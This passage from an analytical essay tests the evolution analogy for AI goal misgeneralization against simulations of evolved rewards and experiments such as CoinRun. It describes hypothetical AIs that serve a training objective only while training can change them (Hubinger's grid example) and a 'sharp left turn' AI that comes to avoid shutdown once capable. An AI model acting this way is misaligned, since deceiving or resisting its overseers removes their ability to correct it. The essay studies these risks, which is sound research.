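The second example is an imaginary future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. It prevents every illness and extends healthy life without changing the child's personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some parents to hold out at first, but almost everyone to accept the treatment once it is cheap and has proved reliable. Parents would still have the children they love, but those children would have no genes to pass on.

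In the sweet-food world, a sperm bank corresponds to a bland but nutritious item, which provides the objective (nutrition) without the proxy (sweetness). The DNA treatment corresponds to a sweet item with no nutritional value.

The DNA example is weaker evidence than the sperm bank example for two reasons. Nobody has faced the choice it describes, so it is only a prediction about what parents would choose. And, as a commenter on Grace's essay pointed out, past selection doesn't settle whether people without DNA would count as failures.

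Symons gives a less exotic case, from a field study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back, to earn enough to smoke for 12 hours. Men who smoked owned less, and men who owned less were less likely to marry. This is good evidence for the weak version, because the smokers were working hard for a reward that was no longer correlated with fitness. It doesn't test the strong version, because nothing suggests that they considered their fitness at all.

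### What the first reading predicts

For the sweet-food world, the reading yields three predictions.

**Evolved rewards give weight to sweetness even when agents can sense births.** This follows from Samuelson and Swinkels' result, as long as the agents learn imperfectly. The weight should also shrink as births become easier to learn from, for example if an offspring takes two units of nutrition instead of 20, or if agents live longer. If the outer loop settled on rewarding births alone while births were still rare and late, that would count against the weak version. The strong version also requires the weight on births to be close to zero, so a reward function that rewards both would support the weak version and count against the strong one. The next section reports results from several simulations that evolved reward functions this way.

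**A sweet-seeker's goal retention falls as sweet items become less likely to be nutritious.** A sweet-seeker and an equally skilled nutrition-seeker gather the same number of items here, so the sweet-seeker's goal retention is the share of sweet items that are nutritious. If sweetness were unrelated to nutrition, it would be 0.5, between the 0.95 and 0.10 already calculated for the old and new worlds. An agent that pursued nutrition and could smell it would score 1 in every world. Agents that pursue both sweetness and nutrition should score between the two.

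A flat line near 1 would count against the weak version. The strong version predicts that goal retention follows the share of nutritious items almost all the way down, even for agents raised afresh that can sense births and have time to learn from them. If these agents came to prefer bland food because it leads to births, that would count against the strong version.

**Learning what fitness is does not change what the agent pursues.** The experimenter stops the outer loop and gives the agents a reliable sign of each item's nutritional value. To check that they understand the sign, the experimenter can reward them with sweet food for pointing out nutritious items. The agents then choose between a sweet item with no nutritional value and a bland, nutritious one. The strong version predicts that they still take the sweet one, and a general switch to bland food would count against it. The weak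 version makes no prediction, because an agent that pursues some proxies could also have the objective as a goal.

People do sometimes change their diet when they learn about nutrition, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote. But they may do it to live longer or look better, which are also proxies. This complication doesn't arise for the foragers, because they die at a fixed age whatever they eat, so nutrition is useful to them only for having offspring.

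A more sophisticated agent, one that understands its training, may serve the outer objective without having it as a goal. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent's goal is to reach corner B of a grid, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. The agent lives through five episodes, and training can change its goal only after the first and second. If it goes to B at once, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. A change of behaviour is therefore evidence against the strong version only if the outer loop has ended and the agent knows this.

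Supporters of the strong version could still explain away any unwelcome result by saying that the foragers never really represented fitness. Barnett and colleagues object that such theories are unfalsifiable. To answer them, supporters would have to accept a test of understanding, such as the one with sweet payments, before seeing what the agents choose.

### Garfinkel's objection

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that the human case should worry us in the way that people who cite it intend. If people had turned out to care only about preserving their genes, the analogy would suggest that training might produce AI systems that care only about preserving their own parameter values. Such systems would have obvious reasons to resist being changed, which sounds worse than what actually happened. But if that observation would have been evidence of danger, the opposite observation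 must be evidence against it, so the fact that people care about other things should be a mild comfort. Garfinkel called the argument a little sophistic and wasn't sure that he endorsed it.

The best reply is that the analogy picks the wrong counterpart for genes. In natural selection, copies of genes are both what persists and the standard of success. In AI training the two are separate, because gradient descent overwrites the weights whenever that improves the score, and developers decide what to score. The counterpart of fitness is therefore the score. If humans had cared only about fitness, that would have been encouraging, because it would have suggested that developers can give an agent a goal by scoring for it. Developers would still have to choose a good goal, but they would know that their choice mattered.

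Part of the objection still stands. A commenter told Garfinkel that training only requires certain behaviour in certain situations, which is alarming because it leaves many possible goals. Garfinkel agreed that this was a reason for concern, but asked what the human example adds to it. The commenter replied that the example adds very little for someone who already accepts the general argument.

Garfinkel also sees some moderately good news in the human record. Ancestors who killed at random usually suffered badly for it, and most people today have a strong aversion to murder. He would give evolution perhaps a B-minus for this, partly because the aversion weakens as the method becomes less like the ancestral ones, so people find it easier to kill with a drone strike than with a rock. A defender of the first reading would expect that weakening, since the aversion formed around the kinds of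 killing our ancestors knew.

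## What simulations of evolving rewards have found

Since the early 1990s, researchers have built simulations in which an outer loop sets what agents find rewarding. Most were studying the origins of curiosity, pleasure or learning, so they didn't design their experiments to test the first reading. Their results bear mainly on its first prediction, that an outer loop will reward proxies even when agents can sense fitness.

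To test whether a proxy is useful, researchers can remove the reward for it from a newborn copy of an evolved agent, let the copy learn in the same world, and compare its fitness with that of an unaltered newborn. Lower fitness means the proxy was helping a limited learner, and higher fitness means it was doing harm. The first reading predicts that proxies help in the old world and do harm in the new one.

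### Where a proxy beats the objective

Singh and colleagues made this comparison in two worlds. In the simpler one, a bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on it. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

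The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it. But the model predicts only from what the bird observes now, without any memory of where it has just been, so it keeps predicting food in places where the bird has eaten before. Singh and colleagues let the outer loop mix two rewards:

r = β_F × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is 0 for an action the bird has only just taken there, and close to 1 for one it hasn't tried there in a long time. The results are averages over 200 randomly drawn worlds:

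| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best mixture found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A simulated bird rewarded only for fitness did worse than one given no reward at all, because it relied on its faulty model and got stuck. A reward for novelty kept the bird checking the corridors.

This result also shows that measuring goal retention requires a comparison agent that is good at pursuing fitness. A copy of the same learner with a fitness reward may be very bad at it. For example, if the comparison agent were the bird rewarded only for eating, the best bird's goal retention would be about 376.

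In the other world, two boxes stand in the corners of a 6 × 6 grid. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. An open box closes again after ten steps on average. As before, eating counts as fitness, and the agent can sense whether it has just eaten.

The best reward function found gave 0.7 for having just eaten while both boxes were open, and 0.3 while only one was. It gave 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, even if the agent was still hungry. Agents with this reward ran back and forth and ate from both boxes, which was usually quicker than waiting for one to close. Agents with the best purely fitness-based reward mostly stayed by one box. Some other candidate rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat. A reward for opening boxes could therefore help or harm fitness in the same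 world, depending on how large the reward was.

Singh and colleagues attribute both results to the agents' limitations. In the box world, an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually learn the best behaviour, but it doesn't live long enough to do so. The bird plans with a faulty model, so even the best plan for getting food under that model leaves it stuck.

These experiments are good evidence for the weak version of the first reading, because the best rewards gave weight to something besides fitness even though the agents could sense fitness directly. The experiments count against the strong version, because every best reward also gave positive weight to fitness. In the box world, eating earned the largest rewards. However, fitness in both worlds consists of eating, which an agent senses as soon as it happens, so it is much easier to build into a reward than inclusive genetic fitness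 would be.

The first reading also predicts that proxies will get less weight where fitness is easier to learn from, and the results from the two worlds fit this. Novelty got almost seven times the weight of eating in the world where the bird couldn't plan its way to food, while opening a box earned at most 0.2 in the world where agents could learn to find food. But the two experiments also used different learners and different sets of possible rewards, so the comparison is only suggestive. Singh and colleagues also searched directly through candidate rewards, so they showed which rewards an outer loop should favour, but not that mutation and selection would find them.

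A reward for fitness can work well if the learner gets enough information. The designers of *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* skipped the evolution of rewards and wrote one to match fitness. At every step, an agent i receives

r = the sum of k(i, j) over all living agents j,

where k(i, j) is the share of genes that i and j have in common. At its death, the agent receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with copies in the distant future counting for less. The program estimates this from the prospects of the agent's surviving relatives.

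This design removes the obstacles that made fitness hard to learn from. Agents receive the reward at every step instead of only at rare births, and they can observe how closely a neighbour is related to them and how large their own family is. Animals get no such reward, which according to the paper is possible only in a simulation.

In one of the paper's worlds, agents forage, reproduce without a partner, and can attack each other for food. They first learned to attack every agent they met. As families grew, this meant killing more and more relatives, until the agents learned to recognize and spare their kin. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them without fighting back. The reward had no term for sacrifice, but an agent's death could leave more copies of its genes.

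The paper compared these agents with others shaped by an evolution strategy, which adjusted behaviour directly to increase family size. The agents with the gene-copy reward lived longer and had larger populations, and they quickly drove the others to extinction when the two kinds shared a world. Because the experiment compared two ways of training behaviour, it can't show whether the same learner would have done better with an evolved proxy.

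There is a hint that it might have. The designers used a denser version of their reward for the history of changing behaviour described above, and again to speed up training in a harder world with sexual reproduction. So even people who could reward fitness exactly sometimes preferred a signal that was presumably easier to learn from.

### How closely evolved rewards track fitness

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early design in which each agent inherits two neural networks. The action network controls the agent's behaviour and changes as the agent learns. The evaluation network rates the results, and its ratings train the action network, but it stays fixed for the agent's lifetime. Evolution acts on the starting weights of both networks, so offspring can inherit behaviour as well as rewards.

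Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of their simulation. They then ran one well-adapted population far past the original time limit, and it eventually died out. We can't tell from the extinction alone whether the population's rewards caused it.

The evaluation networks' task in this experiment was easy because their inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined which agents died and which reproduced. A reward for having energy is so close to a reward for fitness here that the experiment hardly tests the first reading.

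Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, removed this help. Each of their three worlds has 16 states and four actions, and arriving in a state adds −1, 0 or +1 to an agent's fitness. Agents observe each state's number in binary, but not its effect on fitness. An accurate evaluation network was possible in principle, because the state determined the fitness, but the outer loop had to find one by mutation in populations of 60 agents. Batali and Grundy ran each combination of world and agent design ten times.

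In Batali and Grundy's simulations, the agents most like Ackley and Littman's evolved rewards whose correlation with actual fitness levelled off near 0.25 in one world and reached about 0.4 in another. In the third, called small-world, the correlation was just over 0.7 after 200 generations. Giving the agents five times as long to learn did not raise these figures. Batali and Grundy call the evolved rewards fairly accurate in their introduction and not very accurate in their conclusion, and a correlation of 0.7 could support either description.

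Learning reliably improved fitness only in small-world. After 200 generations there, agents with fixed behaviour had an average fitness of 0.44, while comparable agents that learned had 0.58. In this world, it is fairly simple to work out which states are good and where actions lead, but difficult to work out the best action directly. It therefore helped to split the problem, with evolution supplying a rough idea of what was good and each agent learning how to get it.

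Some errors in the rewards were useful. From state 12 in small-world, two actions lead to a state worth −1 and the other two to states worth 0. One evolved agent's evaluation network gave a high rating to state 14, which is worth 0. The learning rule depends only on whether a rating is above 0.5, so if the network had given high ratings only to states worth +1, all four actions from state 12 would have looked equally bad. Because the network overrated state 14, the agent learned to go there and avoid the loss.

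In another design, agents learn a model of where each action leads and choose the action whose predicted result they rate highest. One such agent rated state 8 at about 0.21 and state 4 at about 0.002, although both are worth +1. Yet from state 1 it learned to take the action that leads to state 4, because its model wrongly predicted that this action led to state 8. Someone who read only this agent's reward function would conclude that state 4 was worthless to it.

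Batali and Grundy trace these pairs of errors to the first generations, whose evaluation networks were almost random, so an accurate model was no advantage. Selection favoured models whose errors happened to compensate for those of the evaluation networks, and then favoured evaluation networks that worked well with the distorted models. The models became slightly less accurate over the generations, even though each agent trained its model on what actually happened. In Samuelson and Swinkels' theory, a taste for food can likewise cancel an error of judgement, but the taste does damage if the error changes. Batali and Grundy's agents might be just as vulnerable, but they never left the worlds they evolved in.

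How accurate a reward becomes also depends on what else an agent inherits, because an agent born knowing what to do can do well even with an inaccurate reward. In extra runs, Batali and Grundy gave every newborn random behaviour, so the outer loop could improve the agents only through their rewards. The agents did worse overall, but the evolved rewards tracked fitness more closely than before in one of the two designs tested this way, and about equally well in the other.

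Inherited behaviour also became more important as evolution went on. In one small-world run, agents from generation 400 did better before any learning than agents from generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning. An experimenter who wants evolved rewards to matter in the sweet-food world should therefore make every newborn start with random behaviour.

### Rewards that may do harm

Batali and Grundy's program calculated a fitness score for each agent and used the scores to choose parents. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, used no such score. Their agents move around a flat arena and eat. Food gives them energy, while time and movement use it up. The more energy an agent has, the likelier it is to give birth and the less likely it is to die. A newborn starts with a random neural network, learns by reinforcement learning, and inherits only its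 parent's reward function, with small random changes:

r = w_food × (amount of food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement)

Kanagawa and Doya ran this world five times, for 300 to 400 generations each. The weight on food, w_food, became positive in almost all agents and mostly rose above 4, within an allowed range of −10 to 10. This shows that birth and death alone can produce a sensible proxy for fitness. It is not evidence that an outer loop selects proxies over fitness itself, because the reward function had no term for births and could reward agents only for proxies.

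The weight on movement, w_act, was slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if evolution selects against wasting energy. In the other two it was strongly positive, so those agents got a reward for moving even when it brought no food.

Kanagawa and Doya guess that the positive reward for movement helps newborns, which have to start moving before they have found food. Once an agent can forage, the same reward may make it waste energy. If so, a single proxy helps a learner early in life and harms it later, even if the world stays the same. They suggest that rewards or learning settings might need to change as an agent grows up. When they moved the food from corner to corner of the arena, the weight on movement became mostly negative in all five runs.

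In one version of the simulated world, some food gave only a fifth of the normal energy, and the evolved rewards for eating it ranged from strongly negative to positive. In another, some food was poisonous and reduced the agent's energy. Agents could tell poison from normal food, but in most runs they still evolved a positive reward for eating poison, smaller than the one for normal food.

Kanagawa and Doya did not measure how a taste for poison affects fitness, though it looks like a harmful proxy. It might help newborns in some unnoticed way, or it might lower fitness too little for selection to remove it, so that the weight on poison drifted. In their simulation of mutation without selection, weights spread towards the extremes by chance alone. An experimenter could test these explanations by setting the weight on poison to zero in half of all newborns and comparing how many offspring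 each half has.

If the taste for poison turned out to be harmful, it would show that an outer loop can leave plain mistakes in a reward function, and such mistakes could lower goal retention even before the world changes. The first reading describes something slightly different, because sweetness correlated with nutrition in the old sweet-food world, while eating poison never correlated with having more energy.

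Kanagawa and Doya also found that rewards barely evolved when food was plentiful. In a smaller arena with the same supply of food, agents lived about 120,000 steps on average, compared with about 6,300 in the standard one. Even agents with poor rewards could get enough to eat, so selection on rewards was weak.

This complicates one of the tests of the first reading in the sweet-food world. If producing an offspring takes two units of nutrition instead of 20, agents can learn from births more easily, and the weight on sweetness should shrink. But if reproduction also becomes easy for all agents, all the weights might stay small because selection is weak. The experimenter could avoid this by letting the same fraction of agents reproduce in both versions.

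### Rewards without an outer objective

Recent systems use language models to write reward functions as programs. R²E, for example, still chooses between the candidate programs by a fixed measure of task success. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) uses no such measure. Each member of its population pairs a reward program with a policy trained on it. In every generation, the system tests every policy on every reward. A pair survives if its policy is the best in the population at its own reward and also beats random behaviour.

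In experiments by Bolouri and colleagues, a planning language model looks at the whole population, picks parents and describes what new rewards should encourage, and a second model writes the code. In three runs in each of four simulated environments, this produced a wide range of behaviour. A simulated cheetah, for instance, learned to run backwards. By their measure of diversity, policies in the final populations differed from each other about 1.8 times as much as when they removed the planning model.

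Goal retention has no meaning here because there is no outer objective to retain. The survival rule favours rewards that agents can learn to satisfy well, whether or not doing so is useful for anything else. As it stands, Habitats therefore can't test the first reading's predictions. An experimenter would have to add a measure of fitness and use it to select which rewards survive.

One episode does repeat Singh and colleagues' lesson that, with limited training, the best way to score well on an objective is sometimes to train on a different one. In a world where agents arrange playing cards, a policy trained on one arithmetic reward scored higher on several other rewards than the policies trained on them. Those other rewards disappeared from the population.

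Bolouri and colleagues also tested whether the evolved behaviour was useful for new tasks. Before evolution began, they chose ten tasks in the card world. Afterwards, they froze 15 of the surviving policies from each run and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 episodes, the controller won about 62% of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The controller learned from the new tasks' own rewards, so this result measures how reusable the old skills were, not whether the agents would have kept pursuing their old goals.

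### Tests in a changed world

The table compares how the six simulations handle the conditions that matter for the sweet-food world, and how close each came to including a test after the world changed.

| | What the outer loop set | Could the reward register fitness? | Nearest thing to a changed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman | rewards and starting behaviour | almost, through health and energy | one population continued far past the time limit |
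| Batali and Grundy | rewards and, in most runs, starting behaviour | no direct signal, but the observed state determined fitness | none, since agents evolved separately in each world |
| Singh and colleagues | rewards | yes | food that appears halfway through every life |
| Kanagawa and Doya | rewards | only through food and movement | moving food, to which the agents had adapted |
| *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* | no rewards, because the designers fixed them | yes | a meeting with separately trained rivals |
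| Bolouri and colleagues | rewards | there was no outer fitness measure | new tasks in the same card world |

None of the six moved evolved agents to a world where something the agents found rewarding no longer led to fitness, so they don't directly test the first reading's second prediction, that goal retention falls as the proxy and the objective diverge. They also don't test the reading's third prediction, which would require telling agents with evolved rewards what fitness is and then watching whether their choices change.

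Singh and colleagues came closest with a version of their box world in which the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function made agents spend that time running around and opening empty boxes, which earned them no fitness. But they learned where the boxes were and how to reach them, so they were ready when the food arrived.

But food arrived at the same point in every life, so the outer loop had already taken the change into account. The experimenters could have kept the same reward function and, halfway through life, scattered food on the open ground instead of putting it in the boxes. Opening boxes would then have been useless throughout the agent's life. An agent that kept opening them while food lay nearby would have shown the failure that the first reading predicts, whereas soon giving up the boxes for the food would have been evidence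 against that reading.

Other researchers have evolved rewards in worlds that change. Singh and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Littman and Ackley on nonstationary environments and a 2008 paper by Snel and Hayes on an unstable one. But the first reading's prediction is about changes that the outer loop never encountered, and changes during evolution pose a different problem. If sweetness sometimes marks nutritious food and sometimes poison while the outer loop is still running, agents that like sweetness unconditionally will have fewer offspring, and selection can favour a more flexible reward.

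Such a test would take fairly little computing time with Kanagawa and Doya's published code, since a full run took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. An experimenter could evolve agents in the standard arena, then stop all mutation and selection and raise newborns with the final reward functions in an arena where the formerly normal food is poisonous. Other newborns, rewarded for gaining energy, would show how well the same learner could do. The experimenter would also need to check that these comparison agents had learned to forage competently, because Singh and colleagues' bird did badly even though its reward was exactly right.

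## Second reading: goals generalize worse than capabilities

On the second reading, an AI's abilities will carry over to situations far from its training much better than the goal that training seemed to give it. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Alignment here means that the AI pursues what its developers intended. Testing the claim requires measuring both an agent's abilities and its goal.

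### What experience corrects

Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" when an agent has a false belief. The agent makes false predictions, and training that penalizes bad predictions will fix the belief. But a goal that matched the loss function only in training doesn't make the agent's predictions or plans fail, so nothing pushes the goal towards what the developers wanted.

In the sweet-food world, a forager that expects sweet food in one corner and finds none can correct its belief about where the food is. But if it wants sweet food and gathers 300 sweet items, it has fully achieved its goal, even if 270 of them contained no nutrition.

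*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, compares flaws in two imaginary models. One has a habit of starting its answers to logarithm problems with the digit 2. When its simulation of a bridge goes wrong, it can trace the error to this habit and drop it. The other has learned to value a mixture of being nice and making people dependent on it. It may notice this, but whether it changes depends on what it already wants. Similarly, someone whose adrenaline surges in a maths test tries to calm down because they want to pass. Condoms have separated sex from reproduction, but few people want to change their desire for sex as a result.

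Soares adds that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Abilities therefore form what he calls an attractor well, which training tends to reach from many starting points. The agent could use these abilities for many different goals, and no comparable well pulls it towards the developers' goal. The Goodfire essay gives the example of developers who mean to train a model on weather data but use Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model still knows more than before, but equally careless training in values may give it values the developers didn't intend.

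Soares also makes a stronger claim, that growing abilities undo what training achieved. He imagines a team called OpenMind that trains an AI across many games to let certain characters remove it from play. This works well until the AI becomes able to master fields like physics and bioengineering. It then has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it couldn't achieve its goals afterward, and its trained compliance fails. This "sharp left turn" doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself, because humans far surpassed chimpanzees without redesigning their own brains.

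The basic argument holds only while nothing outside the agent is selecting on its goal. If the outer loop keeps running after the food changes, foragers with a weaker sweet tooth have more offspring, so selection corrects the goal at the speed of the outer loop. Humans invented contraception far too quickly for natural selection to adjust their goals in response. Developers can retrain an AI much faster than evolution changes humans, which is one reason people dispute whether the human case transfers to gradient descent.

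### An agent that fits only one of the first two readings

Suppose an experimenter moves sweet-seeking foragers to the new world and also fills it with walls they can't navigate. They gather ten sweet items instead of 100, and one of the ten is nutritious. An equally clumsy nutrition-seeker would gather ten nutritious items, so goal retention is 0.10, as it was for the skilled foragers. But competence has also fallen to a tenth of what it was.

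This result fits the first reading well, because the agents kept seeking sweet food when it no longer nourished them. It doesn't fit the second reading, because their abilities generalized about as badly as their goal did.

An agent could also fit the second reading and not the first. For example, foragers might become very good at navigating the new world and use that skill to collect pebbles, which had nothing to do with nutrition in the old one. Their abilities would have generalized without their original goal, but they would not be pursuing a proxy for it. Someone who holds only the second reading doesn't have to predict what the new goal will be.

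### The designer who comes back

Yudkowsky wrote that becoming more intelligent is a drastic change of circumstances because it opens up new options. In his 2025 review, Byrnes attributes these options to progress in science and technology, which he describes as a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that work or make sense, and accumulate them so that later ideas build on earlier ones. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data.

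Chimpanzees don't have this loop. Humans do, and they caused their own distribution shift by using it to produce ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, none of which existed in the world that shaped their desires. On Byrnes's account of the second reading, their abilities survived the shift because the same methods of finding things out work in any orderly world, and because experiments show which ideas are false, though not which desires have stopped serving their original purpose.

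Byrnes doesn't think evolution is a close match for AI development, so he replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev wants to make humans with high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar when hungry. She tests the design in Africa and adjusts it until people behave in ways that roughly maximize their fitness. Then she leaves and comes back in 2025.

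The drives she installed are still there, as Sotala would point out. But Byrnes thinks Ev would be surprised by much of what people now do:

- Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of their tattoos.
- Some dislike the drives she gave them and take drugs to change their appetite or attention.
- Many satisfy a drive to explore by playing video games indoors.

The video games fit the first reading's pattern, in which a drive persists after it stops serving its purpose. An interest in Jupiter is harder to trace to anything that once correlated with fitness, so it is more like the pebble example.

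Ev never found a way to make people want fitness itself. This hardly mattered in the test environment, where the drives were enough, but it began to matter as people became better at reshaping their surroundings. Cannell and Grace might reply that Ev should be pleased, since humans are numerous and may one day settle other planets. Byrnes thinks there is no answer to whether she should be pleased, or whether she would mind if people replaced their DNA, because Ev is fictional and readers can give her any final aim they like. He cares only that she would be surprised, as AI developers might be.

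The story also helps clarify how "sharp" the turn has to be. Byrnes imagines that Ev has designed many species and checks on each after 5,000 generations. Any surprises usually come from outside, such as a colder climate. Occasionally a species changes its own habitat, for example by digging holes that alter the soil. Humans did this faster and more wildly than any other species, but it still took many thousands of years. Byrnes expects AI's transition to take longer than one training run. The definition in the Alignment Forum's short wiki entry *Sharp Left Turn* (2024) doesn't include speed.

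Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can supervise an AI while it runs and may be able to test it better in advance than she could. Byrnes takes this objection seriously, but he doubts that testing will be enough, because even knowing people today thoroughly wouldn't tell him what humanity will be like in the far future. Supervision could work as long as people take part in each round of discovery, but he expects developers to build AIs that run the whole process on their own.

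### The opposite thesis

Beren Millidge argues for the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The essay begins with an aside in a paper on training language models, which conjectured that a reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. A reward model is a network that learns to predict how people would rate an output, and developers use its predictions as the reward in training. Millidge gives five reasons for thinking that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about:

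- Reward models are often small additions to a large model, sometimes a single layer, and still work well.
- An AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad and do fairly well. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to deal with.
- Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with mathematical proofs.
- Most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones.
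- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

Millidge adds that people constantly write about their values, so an AI that learns to model the world from their writing picks up those values along the way. To illustrate the thesis, Byrnes says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If people can give an AI their preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do.

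Some kinds of judging are harder than this suggests. Establishing that nobody can hack a program may be harder than writing it, and judging whether an action will have good consequences can be harder than thinking of the action. Millidge also concedes that a policy trained hard against a reward model may find outputs that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

The larger difficulty is that most of Millidge's reasons concern whether an AI can tell what people value, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about what it pursues. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish modelling an objective from internalizing it, and an AI could judge every case correctly but use that knowledge only to predict what people will say. Millidge acknowledges not completely understanding how developers could instil values in an agent that partly plans and partly follows learned habits. The two theses conflict directly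 only for agents that choose actions using a learned model that evaluates outcomes. For such agents, Millidge would expect the model's evaluations to stay reliable even after the agent can no longer act on them.

### The prediction as two curves

To compare the theses in the sweet-food world, take an agent with general ability a and a change in the world of size d, and calculate

- C(a, d) = items gathered after the change / items gathered before it;
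- G(a, d) = goal retention after the change / goal retention before it.

Competence (C) and goal retention (G) are both 1 when d = 0, and each can be plotted as a curve against d. The second reading predicts that C stays high while G falls, and that the gap between them widens as ability (a) increases. Millidge's thesis predicts that G stays above C. Under that thesis, greater ability should, if anything, raise G too, because an agent with a better model of the world can judge outcomes better.

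A third possibility is ordinary failure, in which a change simply confuses the agent. It gathers less food and also loses track of which food is which, so both curves fall together. Goal retention would settle near 0.5, the score for eating whatever is nearest. With invented numbers, the three possibilities might look like this after the same large change:

| | Weak agent: C | Weak agent: G | Able agent: C | Able agent: G | C − G, from weak to able |
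|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | from 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Millidge's thesis | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | from −0.5 to −0.3 |
| Ordinary failure | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | stays at 0 |

A widening gap between competence and goal retention (G) is weaker evidence for the second reading if only competence has risen. A sweet-seeker's G equals the share of sweet items that are nutritious, however skilled the agent is. If abler sweet-seekers cope better with walls, the gap will widen even though their goal has generalized no worse, and the first reading already predicts that. The second reading also predicts that G should fall as ability rises. This could happen if abler agents refine nutritious food into sweets, as humans did, or if they see ways around a restraint that weaker agents obeyed.

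The experimenter's choice of change matters just as much. Swapping which food is nutritious makes foraging no harder, so competence should not fall. Adding walls makes foraging harder but leaves sweet food as nutritious as before, so a sweet-seeker's goal retention should not fall. An experimenter could produce evidence for either side by choosing one of these changes. A fairer test would use many changes, picked without regard to whether they are likely to affect competence or goal retention.

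### Keys, coins and cheese

The best-known experiments on this question used agents trained directly by gradient descent. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, proposed one of them in 2019, set in a maze of keys and chests. If keys are scarce in training, collecting every key is a good strategy for opening chests, because the agent will come across plenty of chests on the way. Barnett suggested then making keys plentiful and comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one as good as possible at collecting keys and the other at opening chests.

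Barnett meant the keys to correspond to calories, which were scarce for our ancestors and people still crave now that they are abundant. When Langosco and colleagues ran a version of the experiment, the agent collected surplus keys, as Barnett had hoped. Sometimes the pictures of its own keys in a corner of the screen distracted it, and it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

The agents that ran past the moved coin in Langosco and colleagues' experiments with the platform game CoinRun had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. They still dodged monsters on their way to the end, but picked up the coin only slightly more often than they would have by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, also found that a standard agent beat its baseline by only 3.63%, and suggested that even this margin might come from skill at avoiding monsters and not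 getting stuck.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to the corner.

In all three games, the agents stayed competent after the environment changed but no longer pursued the intended goal. The second reading predicts this pattern, whereas an ordinary failure to generalize would have reduced competence too. But the first reading also predicts these results, because moving right, going to the corner and collecting keys were all correlated with reward in training. The changes were also of a kind that doesn't affect competence. For example, moving the coin to the middle of a level doesn't make the level harder to run through.

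The training also explains much of the gap. Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for this kind of failure: training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward throughout. If the levels are too alike, agents tend to memorize sequences of moves and then fail at everything in a new level. CoinRun's 100,000 levels had different obstacles, but the coin was always in the same place. The agents therefore learned to handle new obstacles without ever having to learn to look for the coin elsewhere.

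The goal generalized much better when the researchers also varied the coin's position, even when they placed it at random in only 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. The mouse needed more variation in the cheese's position. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the mouse found randomly placed cheese more often, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

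These remedies are evidence against the idea that goals are much harder to teach than skills. A supporter of the second reading can reply that the researchers knew which proxy to separate from the intended goal. Developers who train an AI on thousands of varied tasks may not know which proxies it has learned, and so may not know what else to vary.

The experiments don't give two curves either. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires a capable agent to earn low reward in the new environment, but as Marklund and colleagues point out, it doesn't formally specify how low. The experiments also provide little evidence about the inner optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate any, since an agent can have the wrong goal without searching through plans.

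### Later experiments

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to separating the two measurements. Most of its graphs plot agents' preferences against their capabilities. This is a useful precaution because reaching an object in the study's small mazes is poor evidence of skill. Even an agent moving at random usually reached one before time ran out.

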